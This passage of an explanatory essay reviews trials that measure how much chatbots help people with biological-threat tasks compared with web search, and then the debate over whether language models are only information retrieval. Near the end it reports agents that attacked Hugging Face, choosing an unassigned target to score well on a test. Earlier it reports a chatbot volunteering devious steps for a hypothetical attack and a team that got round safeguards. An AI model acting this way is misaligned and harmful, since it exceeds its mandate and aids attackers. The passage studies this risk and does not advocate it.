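Most work in biology, unlike the attack on Hugging Face, needs somebody in a laboratory, so the debate about biological risk is largely about how much a chatbot helps that person. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure this by comparing people who have a chatbot with people who have only the web.

### What the comparison tests

When a company says that the information in its chatbot's answers is publicly available, it implies that people could do just as well with a search engine. Researchers can test this by comparing people who have a chatbot and the internet with people who have only the internet. They usually assign people to the two groups at random and give everyone the same task. Both groups can reach the same public information, so if the chatbot group does better by more than chance would explain, the chatbot must be adding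 something besides access to that information.

A trial that finds no difference is harder to interpret. The chatbot may add nothing, but the same result will appear if the task is so easy that everyone succeeds or so hard that almost everyone fails, and trials have had both problems.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that the web is full of contradictory and misleading pages, and that a good enough chatbot could guide users to the reliable ones. The chatbot could also work with a user's own data and suggest a remedy when a step fails, which a web page can't do for a problem its author didn't foresee.

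David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, described how a chatbot might also help by raising points the user never thought of. He was one of several biosecurity experts who told The New York Times in April 2026 about their experiences testing chatbots for AI companies. According to SFist, the chatbot he tested added steps of its own to a hypothetical attack, with a "deviousness and cunning" that he found chilling. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, said that some chatbots combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning.

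The companies' reply that such information is public doesn't really answer Relman, who objected to what the chatbot selected and volunteered, not to where the facts came from. But his account can't show how much difference the chatbot would make, because there was no comparison group and a novice may not be able to tell, as an expert can, which unrequested suggestions are worth having.

### The first trials of written plans

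RAND ran the first of these trials with language models from the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 teams of three researchers playing malicious groups. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the web, and the other two each also had one of two language models.

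Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, four of them for biological feasibility (B) and four for operational feasibility (O). The researchers combined the two scores as

viability = √(B × O)

This scoring method penalizes a plan that is good in only one of the two areas. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave a viability score of 2.37, while a simple average would have given 2.88.

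The teams with only the web scored higher on average, at 3.52 against 3.30 for the teams with a model. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64 per cent of the time. No team wrote a plan that the judges considered good enough to carry out.

Twelve teams are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The published statistics imply that the result is compatible with a true gain of up to about three-quarters of a point. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams that had models but little knowledge of biology came last and third from last of all 15. A third extra team, skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, had the highest score, 5.24, but it got its biology mainly from reading academic papers carefully. The judges also did not formally discuss its plan, a step that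 lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. The same deduction would have put it below the best ordinary team, which scored 5.11.

One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. One team said it "just saves time". The other model answered more readily, but some of its users found that checking its answers cancelled out much of the benefit. The trial therefore tested what people could get from two chatbots with safeguards in 2023, and is much weaker evidence of what the models could have done without those safeguards.

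Walsh (2024) objected that RAND's researchers had studied only the writing of plans, and so overstated their result when they concluded that language models don't increase the risk of a biological attack.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial with 50 students and 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience. Half of each group had only the web, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each participant worked alone to answer five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Experts scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. Someone who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps that depended on it.

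GPT-4 raised average accuracy scores by 0.88 points for biologists and 0.25 for students, and completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant, and with about 25 people in each group, the trial could have detected only very large effects. It isn't clear why the biologists gained more. They may have asked better questions, but only they used a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse requests.

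GPT-4 saved participants no time, as they took about 20 to 30 minutes per question with or without it. They also found relevant papers on the web more easily than OpenAI had expected, which left the chatbot less to add. Even the small gain in completeness may partly reflect better recording, because a chatbot writes down every detail, whereas someone using the web may find a detail and not record it.

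Anthropic got a very different result in 2025. It gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the web alone or the web and a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic reports that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with the web alone, and that their plans had substantially fewer errors that would have made the plan fail. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had only eight to ten people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

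The models had improved a lot in two years, and Anthropic believes this explains why its result differed from RAND's. But Anthropic also removed the refusals that had frustrated RAND's teams, so the two trials don't show how much of the change came from better models. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published through RAND, agrees with Anthropic about the newer models. It concludes that models can already guide motivated users, based on examples of what models can do rather than a controlled trial.

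### Biologists with a 2026 model

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports a trial with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons expertise. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for a difficult virology task that other scientists had already published. The grading scheme listed 18 critical failures, each enough to make the procedure fail.

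| Who wrote the procedure | Number of participants or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better procedures than a control group of six who had only the web. This is good evidence that a recent model helps even trained scientists more than the web alone does. But nobody wrote a procedure that would have worked. The best one had two critical failures, and all but two of the participants using Mythos Preview wrote procedures with at least four.

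The averages are also rough. Biologists did worse with Opus 4.6 than earlier participants had done with the older Opus 4.5. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Either the extra day made a large difference, or the averages for groups of ten vary by about one failure for reasons unrelated to the model.

A plan with four fatal errors can still be a better starting point than one with seven. If someone using the plan had a 50 per cent chance of finding and fixing each error (an invented figure), they would fix all seven less than 1 per cent of the time and all four about 6 per cent of the time. But fixing errors takes practical experience, so many people's chance of fixing each one may be far lower.

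The agents did about as well as the biologists using the same model, so in this task, the biologists seem to have added little.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to work with Mythos Preview and judge how much it helped. They typically rated it 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved experts meaningful time. Several specialists noticed that it helped most where they knew least, but one warned that people are also worst at spotting errors outside their own field. Relman's chatbot volunteered useful additions, but the specialists found that Mythos Preview tended to elaborate on flawed ideas instead of challenging them.

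In another exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. The graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. Anthropic describes no control group, so the exercise doesn't measure how much the model improved the plans.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that a later model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if its safeguards were off. Three months later, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged the company to run more evaluations with people.

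### The Virology Capabilities Test

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers more often give models written tests. One of the most widely used in biosecurity is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio. Its questions cover problems that arise in virology laboratories and often include images, so the test comes close to measuring whether a model can help when a step fails. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones.

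SecureBio compared the models with virologists, who answered questions in their own specialities. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except a language model or a colleague. The table shows their average alongside later results for novices and two of Anthropic's models.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with only the web | 5.1% |
| Virologists | 22.2% |
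| Novices with language models from 2025 | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 57.4% |

The virologists' score of 22 per cent is low partly because one wrong judgement loses the whole question. Someone who judged each of six statements correctly 78 per cent of the time, independently, would get the whole question right only about 22 per cent of the time. At 91 per cent per statement, the score would be about 57 per cent. The scoring therefore makes the gap between virologists and the best models look larger than the difference in their accuracy on single statements.

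The test also leaves out part of the work a user would have to do. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the details needed for an answer, whereas a beginner whose experiment has failed must first notice what went wrong and describe it, perhaps without knowing the right words.

### Novices at a computer

The two scores for novices come from a larger trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The trial tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems that they could do entirely on a computer. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, switching between working with models and without them. The other 47 knew some science and programming, and most did a single long task, either with models or without. Participants had 13 hours for the longest tasks.

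The abstract says that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. These figures are odds ratios, which aren't the same as ratios of accuracy. If p is the probability of a correct answer,

odds = p / (1 − p)

The control group got about 5 per cent of answers right, so its odds were 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22 and an accuracy of about 18 per cent, close to the "over 17%" that Zhang and colleagues report. Novices with models were therefore about three and a half times as accurate. The same calculation gives an interval of about 12 to 27 per cent.

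That is still a large improvement, and it casts serious doubt on the idea that a chatbot offers nothing beyond what a novice could find with a search engine. Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. But the novices still got more than four answers in five wrong, and they were overconfident, averaging about 45 per cent when they said they were completely certain.

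The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 49.2 per cent and novices with models scored 25.3 per cent. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, novices with models scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. A few participants had found some of that test's questions online, which may have helped them.

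Some novices had the right answer but submitted a wrong one because they didn't know which answers were right. About half expressed uncertainty when they compared the answers of different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but deferring would be bad advice in general because it works only when the model is right more often than the user.

One exception was a set of long virology problems, on which the control group scored 58.2 per cent and the group with models 53.4 per cent, too close to count as a difference. Everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage, because nobody had to find the paper. If so, the models help novices partly by finding the right source in an enormous literature. The researchers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result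 is only suggestive.

### In the laboratory

Few trials have asked people to do the laboratory work itself. In 2024 Anthropic had eight people carry out basic procedures, and those with Claude did no better than those with only the web. Everybody did surprisingly well, so Claude had little room to help. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may matter less than many people think, but the trial was too small and its procedures too easy to support much of a conclusion. In 2025 Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten novices try to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Those with a language model did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

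The largest trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people to use either the web alone (76) or the web and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (77). Participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work, and most were undergraduates. They spent 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, trying to complete five tasks. They received only safety training and a list of goals, with no procedures, and had to choose the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

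Three of the tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Five of the 76 people with only the web completed all three (6.6 per cent), as did four of the 77 with models (5.2 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759), so the trial provides no evidence that models helped people complete all three tasks.

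The trial gives some sign that the models helped people get further. In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the group without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

So few people completed all three tasks that the main comparison had little chance of finding a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rate they observed, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only about 36 per cent of the time.

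They therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies in that range.

Suppose 20 out of 100 novices would succeed at some laboratory task with only the web. With language models, the central estimate is that 28 would succeed, with an interval from about 15 to 52. That range includes a moderate loss, no effect, and well over a doubling, but a tripling is unlikely. Hong and colleagues put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5 per cent.

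This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that mid-2025 models would turn a typical beginner into a competent virologist. But it doesn't show that models are useless in the laboratory, because a doubling lies well inside the interval. The estimate is an average for novices using those models, so it sets no limit on what a particularly able person might gain or on what newer models can do.

### Why the results at a desk and a bench differ

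Zhang and colleagues found that models multiplied accuracy by about 3.5, while Hong and colleagues found that they multiplied success by about 1.4. The intervals overlap slightly, since the lower end of Zhang's corresponds to about 2.4, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

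The obvious explanation is that text can't convey manual skill. The trial by Hong and colleagues offers some support for this, because both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Videos show what a healthy cell culture looks like and how to hold a pipette.

The results of the individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Growing cells depends heavily on technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the control group managed it, and it was the task where models helped most. Assembling DNA required participants to analyse sequences and choose the right materials, which is largely desk work, and the models frequently gave wrong answers on this task. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right materials no more often than the control group. At least some of the failures in the lab came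 from errors in the information that a beginner couldn't recognize.

People may also have used the models poorly. All participants had four hours of training with language models before the trial, but 40 per cent of those given models never uploaded a photograph, an obvious way to ask what is wrong with a dish of cells. More training might have helped. But those who used the models more heavily didn't succeed more often at growing cells, so heavier use alone probably wouldn't close the gap.

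Some of the gap comes from how the researchers measured success. In the computer trial, each correct answer counted by itself. Participants in the laboratory had to complete long procedures without a serious mistake, though even a small error can ruin weeks of work, and for the main result they had to complete three such procedures.

Both trials used models from roughly the same months of 2025, so the models' age doesn't explain the gap between the results. It does limit how well either trial's results apply to late 2026. Claude Mythos Preview scores more than twice as high as virologists on SecureBio's test, and a current model might make fewer of the mistakes that misled the participants who assembled DNA. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of laboratory skill.

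Refusals don't explain the gap either, although they clearly held back RAND's teams in 2023. Hong and colleagues used models without the separate filters that block dangerous requests, and in the computer trial, about 90 per cent of participants who had models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards.

### Search engines that contain AI

Search engines now write answers with AI, so researchers who want an internet-only control group have to keep its members from using AI. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries and known chatbot sites on the laptops and the network. Four of the 76 people in their control group still admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

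A control group that uses AI makes the measured benefit too small. If a share c of the control group gets the full benefit of AI anyway, then

measured difference = (1 − c) × true difference

If the true difference were 20 percentage points and 40 per cent of the control group used AI, a trial would measure a difference of only 12 points. This underestimate must have been small in the trial by Hong and colleagues, because so few people reported using AI. It could be much larger in a trial where participants were simply told to use the web as they normally do. No firewall can remove all the ordinary web pages that people wrote with a chatbot's help.

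If a trial blocks AI, its control group represents the web of several years ago. That is the right comparison for measuring what AI in general adds to older technology, but not for measuring what one more chatbot adds to those already available. Anthropic says it measures uplift against the tools of 2023, so its baseline doesn't rise with each new model.

### What the trials leave out

These trials mostly test whether a chatbot can help someone find, combine and apply existing knowledge. OpenAI scored its participants' answers for innovation, and both groups scored low, but the questions didn't require anything new. The biologists who used Mythos Preview worked on a published procedure. Such a task makes little use of a model's ability to generate new designs, as Evo did with bacteriophages.

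The trials also do not measure what happens when a model acts. Participants typed questions and carried out the answers themselves, except in Anthropic's five runs, where the model wrote the procedure as an agent. An agent that orders supplies or controls laboratory equipment would remove some of the steps where the novices went wrong, but it could also make mistakes that a person would have caught.

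Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. Real attackers would have to obtain these without attracting attention, and a chatbot might or might not help them do so. The participants also worked alone and couldn't ask for help, even in an online forum. A group that included one trained biologist might benefit much more from the same model, since a biologist would recognize more of its errors. None of the three laboratory trials tested how much models help experienced scientists at the bench.

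Trials also can't measure how many more people might attempt something because of a chatbot, though the participants' confidence gives some indication. Novices with models were more confident than those without at every stage of the computer trial, and both groups were overconfident in their answers.

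## The case that models are still a form of information retrieval

Even if a chatbot helps a novice more than a search engine does, it may be only a better way to find what other people have written. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made this case since at least 2022. She calls language models "cultural technologies" and groups them with writing, print and libraries.

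In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". He calls a technology cultural only if it changes how ideas pass between people, as writing and sound recording did, though all technologies are cultural in the loose sense that people pass them on to one another.

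Gopnik illustrates the idea with the folk tale of stone soup, according to the John Templeton Foundation. Villagers make a rich soup by adding carrots, onions and chicken to a pot of stones and water. The stones represent the training methods, and the food represents the writing of millions of people, along with the work of those who label data, refine prompts and rate answers. Gopnik also thinks that models imitate while children innovate. But the title of a 2023 talk that Brown describes in *Rethinking AI*, "What Four-year-olds Can Do and AI Can't (Yet)", suggests that this could change.

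*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the view and adds a comparison with markets and bureaucracies, which it calls "social technologies" because they condense what many people know into something others can use. If frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price of coffee rises, and a café owner who never heard about the frost buys less. A model similarly condenses an enormous body of writing and lets people rework it, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

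### From training to the card catalogue

Shalizi's essay gives the technical side of the argument. It begins with the penalty that training lowers, the average of −log P(next token), which is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose "pepper" follows "salt and" 80 per cent of the time and "vinegar" follows it 20 per cent of the time (invented figures). If the model gives "pepper" a probability of q, its average penalty is

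−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is lowest at q = 0.8, where it is 0.50, and rises to 0.93 at q = 0.99. A model that assigns too high a probability to "pepper" therefore does worse than one that copies the real proportions.

A prompt then selects part of this distribution. When someone asks for a letter of complaint, the model samples from the kinds of text that would follow such a request.

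Most long prompts are new, so the training text contains nothing that follows them exactly. A database would return an empty result. A model gives a sensible answer because it treats similar contexts as if they were partly the same, which statisticians call smoothing. In simplified form,

P(word | new context) = Σ wᵢ P(word | context i)

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for more similar contexts. Suppose a collection of recipes never mentions roast kohlrabi, and the model gives roast turnip a weight of 0.6 and roast parsnip 0.4. If "butter" comes next in half of the turnip passages and a quarter of the parsnip ones, its probability for kohlrabi is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 40 per cent. A real model keeps no list of contexts, but Shalizi regards its attention layers as a form of smoothing.

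He concludes that nobody needs to suppose that models have goals, reason or plan. Telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. As a student he learned to use paper card catalogues, which also put readers in touch with other people's minds. He thinks fearing an uncontrollable AI makes about as much sense as fearing that those catalogues would run wild.

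### Blurry pictures and orange juice

Smoothing loses detail because it ignores some differences between contexts. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) compares this loss to JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail. Someone looking for an exact sequence of words will find only an approximation, but it won't look like one because the prose is fluent.

Chiang gives the example of Xerox photocopiers that compressed images in a similar way. They printed numbers that were readable but wrong, so the errors were harder to notice than smudges would have been. He thinks chatbots' false statements arise in much the same way.

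*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on a computer science blog, objects that a JPEG is the wrong kind of compression to compare a chatbot to. It suggests treating everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice to make concentrate. The chatbot adds new randomness when it writes, so it produces the same kind of text with different random details.

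The JPEG comparison works well for a telephone number or a quotation, which a model can copy incorrectly, but less well for a new recipe, which has no original. The orange juice comparison allows for new text but suggests that it will be much like the old. Neither comparison would lead anyone to expect a model to produce a valid proof for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve.

### Stored intellect and live intelligence

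Shalizi borrows another comparison from the historian Jacques Barzun. In *The House of Intellect* (1959), Barzun used "intelligence" for an ability that belongs to one person and dies with them, and "intellect" for intelligence that a community has stored as signs, habits and chains of reasoning. His example was the alphabet. Inventing it took great intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. Charlemagne, who was certainly intelligent, never learned it.

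Much of this stored intellect consists of formulas and conventions. Scientific papers in a given field follow nearly the same plan, which makes them dull but lets a reader quickly find which chemicals the researchers used. People normally learn these conventions through long practice. A language model has learned nearly all of them, so Shalizi expects models to supply stored intellect on demand, but not creative intelligence.

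Models can still be harmful if all they do is retrieve information. Barzun wrote that intellect can "make up for the lack of intelligence" as well as amplify it. If a model gives people better access to stored intellect, novices should be able to do things they couldn't do before, as they did in the computer-based biology trial. So a trial that finds uplift is not evidence against the library view.

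### Where the argument is weakest

Shalizi's description fits the first stage of training better than what developers do afterwards. He acknowledges in a footnote that developers can deliberately make a model learn a distribution different from that of its training text, and that training on human ratings does this to some extent. He calls the possibilities huge, and gives the example of a hobbyist's image model that was trained almost entirely on the output of its earlier versions and draws pictures of a fantasy world.

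Reward training can change the distribution a great deal. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities, and the ideal result is then

P(text after) ∝ P(text before) × e^(R/β)

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1. Correct answers gain a factor of about 22,000 over wrong ones, so a model that was right once in 10,000 attempts would be right about 69 per cent of the time. It would be odd to say that such a model had been retrieving the answer all along.

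*Inverse Knowledge Search over Verifiable Reasoning* (Li, Huang et al., 2025) argues that reward training has made models write a kind of text that the web hardly contains. Scientists usually publish their conclusions and leave out most of the steps, so a model that only imitated the web would almost never write a long derivation. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with equations rather than measurements. The paper also claims that any given derivation has a probability near zero on the web, but the same is true of almost any long text. Even if every token had a probability of 0.9, a particular text of 1,000 tokens would have a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁵. The paper would need to show that long derivations are rare as a class.

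Farrell and colleagues treat the later training as further human input, because tens of thousands of people rate models' answers. This is a good reply where people do the rating, but a weaker one where a program checks the answers, although people still write the program and usually the problems.

Smoothing explains sensible answers when similar questions have similar answers. In a block-stacking puzzle, moving one block can change the whole plan, so blending the plans for arrangements that look alike would usually fail. To succeed, the model has to treat arrangements as similar when the same method solves them, and then carry out that method. Someone could still call this smoothing, just as Kambhampati called it approximate retrieval, but the word would then cover much of what people usually mean by reasoning.

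The step from "this is a probability model" to "this does not reason" is the weakest in the argument. A statistician could accurately describe a pocket calculator as a device that gives "56" a probability of 1 after "7 × 8 =", but the calculator would still be multiplying. Similarly, a model that has to predict the answers to many new sums can match the distribution only if it gets the sums right. Shalizi is amazed that Markov models, which choose the next item using only a limited stretch of what came before, can do what chatbots do. But the class of Markov models is so broad that it includes any digital computer, if the contents of the computer's memory count as its current state.

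A story in Shalizi's essay shows that a system can prove theorems even when each of its parts only follows simple rules, so the parts can reveal little about the whole. In January 1956 the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had designed the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems, but their computer hadn't arrived. Simon gathered his wife, some graduate students and his three children, aged nine, eleven and thirteen, and gave each of them a card with the rules for one part of the program. They proved the theorems by following their cards. Simon said they were no more responsible for the proofs than the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*, whom Socrates leads through a geometry problem. Shalizi uses the story to show how much an organization of people can resemble a computer program.

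None of this proves that models have goals, and Shalizi may well be right that a model told to act as an agent is only continuing a text. But when an agent's software runs that text, a command to delete a file deletes it, whether or not the model had a goal. The agent may then have to respond to an error message that no server has produced before. A card catalogue does nothing like this. Salvaggio, a critic of the industry, observes that companies now sell agents more as systems that build things than as systems that know things, and he accepts that this makes the critic's task harder.

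### Libraries or librarians

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald test the library view, which they call "bibliotechnism", by asking where the meaning of a model's words comes from. A library holds what others have written, while a librarian has beliefs and intentions and can say something new.

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. The word on a photocopy of that page also refers to him, even if the page blew into the machine by accident, because a chain of causes connects the copy to the original. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning. If models are like libraries, all the meaning in their output must be derivative.

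New sentences seem to be a problem for this view, since there is no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that picks single words at random from a corpus and happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". They judge that each word would have a meaning but the string would not, just as sand that the wind blew into the shape of that sentence would have no meaning. They then imagine a program that swaps the names in real sentences and produces "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it has a meaning because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original sentence.

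Grammar alone can't explain why a new sentence makes sense, because a sentence can be grammatical nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." One proposal is that a model passes on the intelligibility of its training text. Trained on intelligible text, it writes intelligible text, and trained on gibberish it would almost certainly write gibberish. The words in a new sentence can therefore get their meanings from earlier writers, while whatever makes them fit together comes from the whole body of text. This improves the library view, which otherwise has trouble explaining why most of what a chatbot writes makes sense.

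Newly coined names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him that before, so its reference can't have come from earlier writing. In a stronger version, the model would draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and use those names to describe it. The reference of those names couldn't come from the training text, because the picture didn't exist when that text was written.

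The reference might still come from people at some other point. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

| Whose intentions might supply the reference | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers | Models without such training also seem to write meaningful text |
| The developers | The same model would then write meaningful text if they built it as a chatbot, but not if they built it to measure the probability of sentences |
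| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process could have produced the same prompt by chance |
| The reader | A reader can also find meaning in marks that the wind has made in sand |

They think the reader is the most promising of the four and don't claim to have refuted it.

The simplest explanation, they argue, is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Saying that a woman wanted coffee explains why she bought a cup far more simply than an account of her cells would, but saying that an apple wants to reach the ground explains its fall no better than gravity does. If interpretationism is right, coined names are evidence that models have intentions, and anyone who thinks it might be right should treat them as some evidence.

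One weakness of the argument is that Lederman and Mahowald assume, without measuring it, that models can do these tasks reliably. Philosophers also disagree about interpretationism. Moreover, ordinary software creates new names too. A shop's database gives each new order a number that has never referred to anything before, and nobody thinks the database has intentions. Unlike those order numbers, the name "Marion Starlight" didn't come from a rule that a programmer wrote. The developers' intentions therefore explain the model's output less well than the database's, but perhaps they shouldn't be ruled out as an explanation.

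Having intentions would not make a system very capable. Lederman and Mahowald point out that rabbits and spiders have beliefs and desires without being superintelligent. A system without intentions could also be very capable, since a set of working instructions would be just as useful to a reader, or as dangerous, even if all its meaning derived from human writing.

### Large effects without minds

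Farrell and colleagues argue that thinking of models as cultural technologies "increases rather than decreases their potential impact", whereas people who call a chatbot just another library usually mean that there is little to worry about. They say advances in printing played an important part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. They don't claim that every cultural technology matters this much, and suggest that Wikipedia's effects may have been limited.

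They expect models to threaten the jobs of knowledge workers and to concentrate power in the companies that own the systems. They also worry that culture will become more uniform, because models are most accurate about what is common in their training text. Earlier societies dealt with similar problems by creating institutions such as libel law and peer review for print, and deposit insurance for banks. People had to fight for these institutions, which only partly worked.

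In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell contrasts this view with two others. One is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI escapes human control within a few years. The other treats AI as a "normal technology" that will spread slowly, like electricity. Farrell thinks people have been living through a slow upheaval since the Industrial Revolution, surrounded by markets and bureaucracies, vast systems that nobody fully understands and that operate without regard for whom they harm. He counts language models as the latest of these systems.

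But the library view changes which dangers get attention. Farrell and colleagues think talk of superintelligent agents distracts from real problems. If they are wrong about what models can become, governments that follow their advice would prepare for the wrong dangers.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, call models social actors and reject the idea that they are "passive tools". A social actor, in their sense, is anything whose behaviour influences that of others in a social system, and they explicitly don't claim that models are conscious. They are most concerned about people who act on a chatbot's advice with little checking, though they say nobody yet knows how common this is. These people's decisions may become training data, so future models would learn from behaviour that earlier models shaped. Filtering out machine-written text wouldn't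 solve the problem, because people would have written this text themselves.

This disagreement is smaller than it looks. A newspaper or a stock market is probably also a social actor under such a broad definition. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also compare models with print and search engines.

### What would count against the view

The library view makes two claims, one about where models' abilities come from and one about what models do. The first is that these abilities depend on human writing and work. Almost no result could refute this claim, because when a model proves a theorem, a defender can always point to the earlier papers it built on, but the same is true of human mathematicians.

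The claim about what models do is easier to test. Farrell and colleagues predict that models will be least accurate in situations that were rare or absent in their training text. They also say that models lack abilities people and animals have, such as acting on a changing world, revising their picture of it as evidence comes in, and setting new goals. They argue that larger models trained on more data "won't change this". Shalizi adds that models aren't reasoning or planning systems.

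Evidence against these claims would include models reliably solving problems unlike anything in their training text, and agents changing their methods when the world doesn't behave as expected. Both now exist to some degree. A model has learned to play games without being told the rules, and agents have broken into a simulated network for which nobody had written a solution. Models still do worse when a problem looks unfamiliar, as Farrell and colleagues predict, but for the best models the drop is far smaller than it was in 2023. Shalizi's statement that models don't plan is now very hard to defend unless "planning" means something more than choosing and revising steps to reach a goal.

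Defenders of the view have not changed their minds. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (August 2025), Farrell accepted that models had "certainly improved on various metrics" but noted that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was playing down talk of human-level AI. The strongest results on planning, proofs and computer attacks came later. In March 2026, Shalizi updated his essay with a link to a further statement of the argument that he had written with Farrell, so he evidently still held the view then.

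Defenders of the retrieval view have a stronger case on the question of goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face chose a target that nobody had given them, which looks like setting a new goal. But they did it to score well on a test that OpenAI had set, so a defender could call the attack a new way of pursuing an existing goal. An agent that persistently pursued a project unrelated to its instructions or to anything its training had rewarded would be much harder to describe as a form of information retrieval.

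## What safeguards and laws assume about the source of risk

If language models are a form of information retrieval, the obvious way to make one safer is to filter dangerous information out of its training text. Other safeguards assume that the danger lies in a model's answers or actions. Training a chatbot to refuse certain requests restricts its answers but leaves its knowledge in place, and limiting an agent's access to networks and tools reduces what it can do. Lawmakers have also had to take a position, mainly by deciding whether information that is already public can add to risk.

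### Filtering the training text

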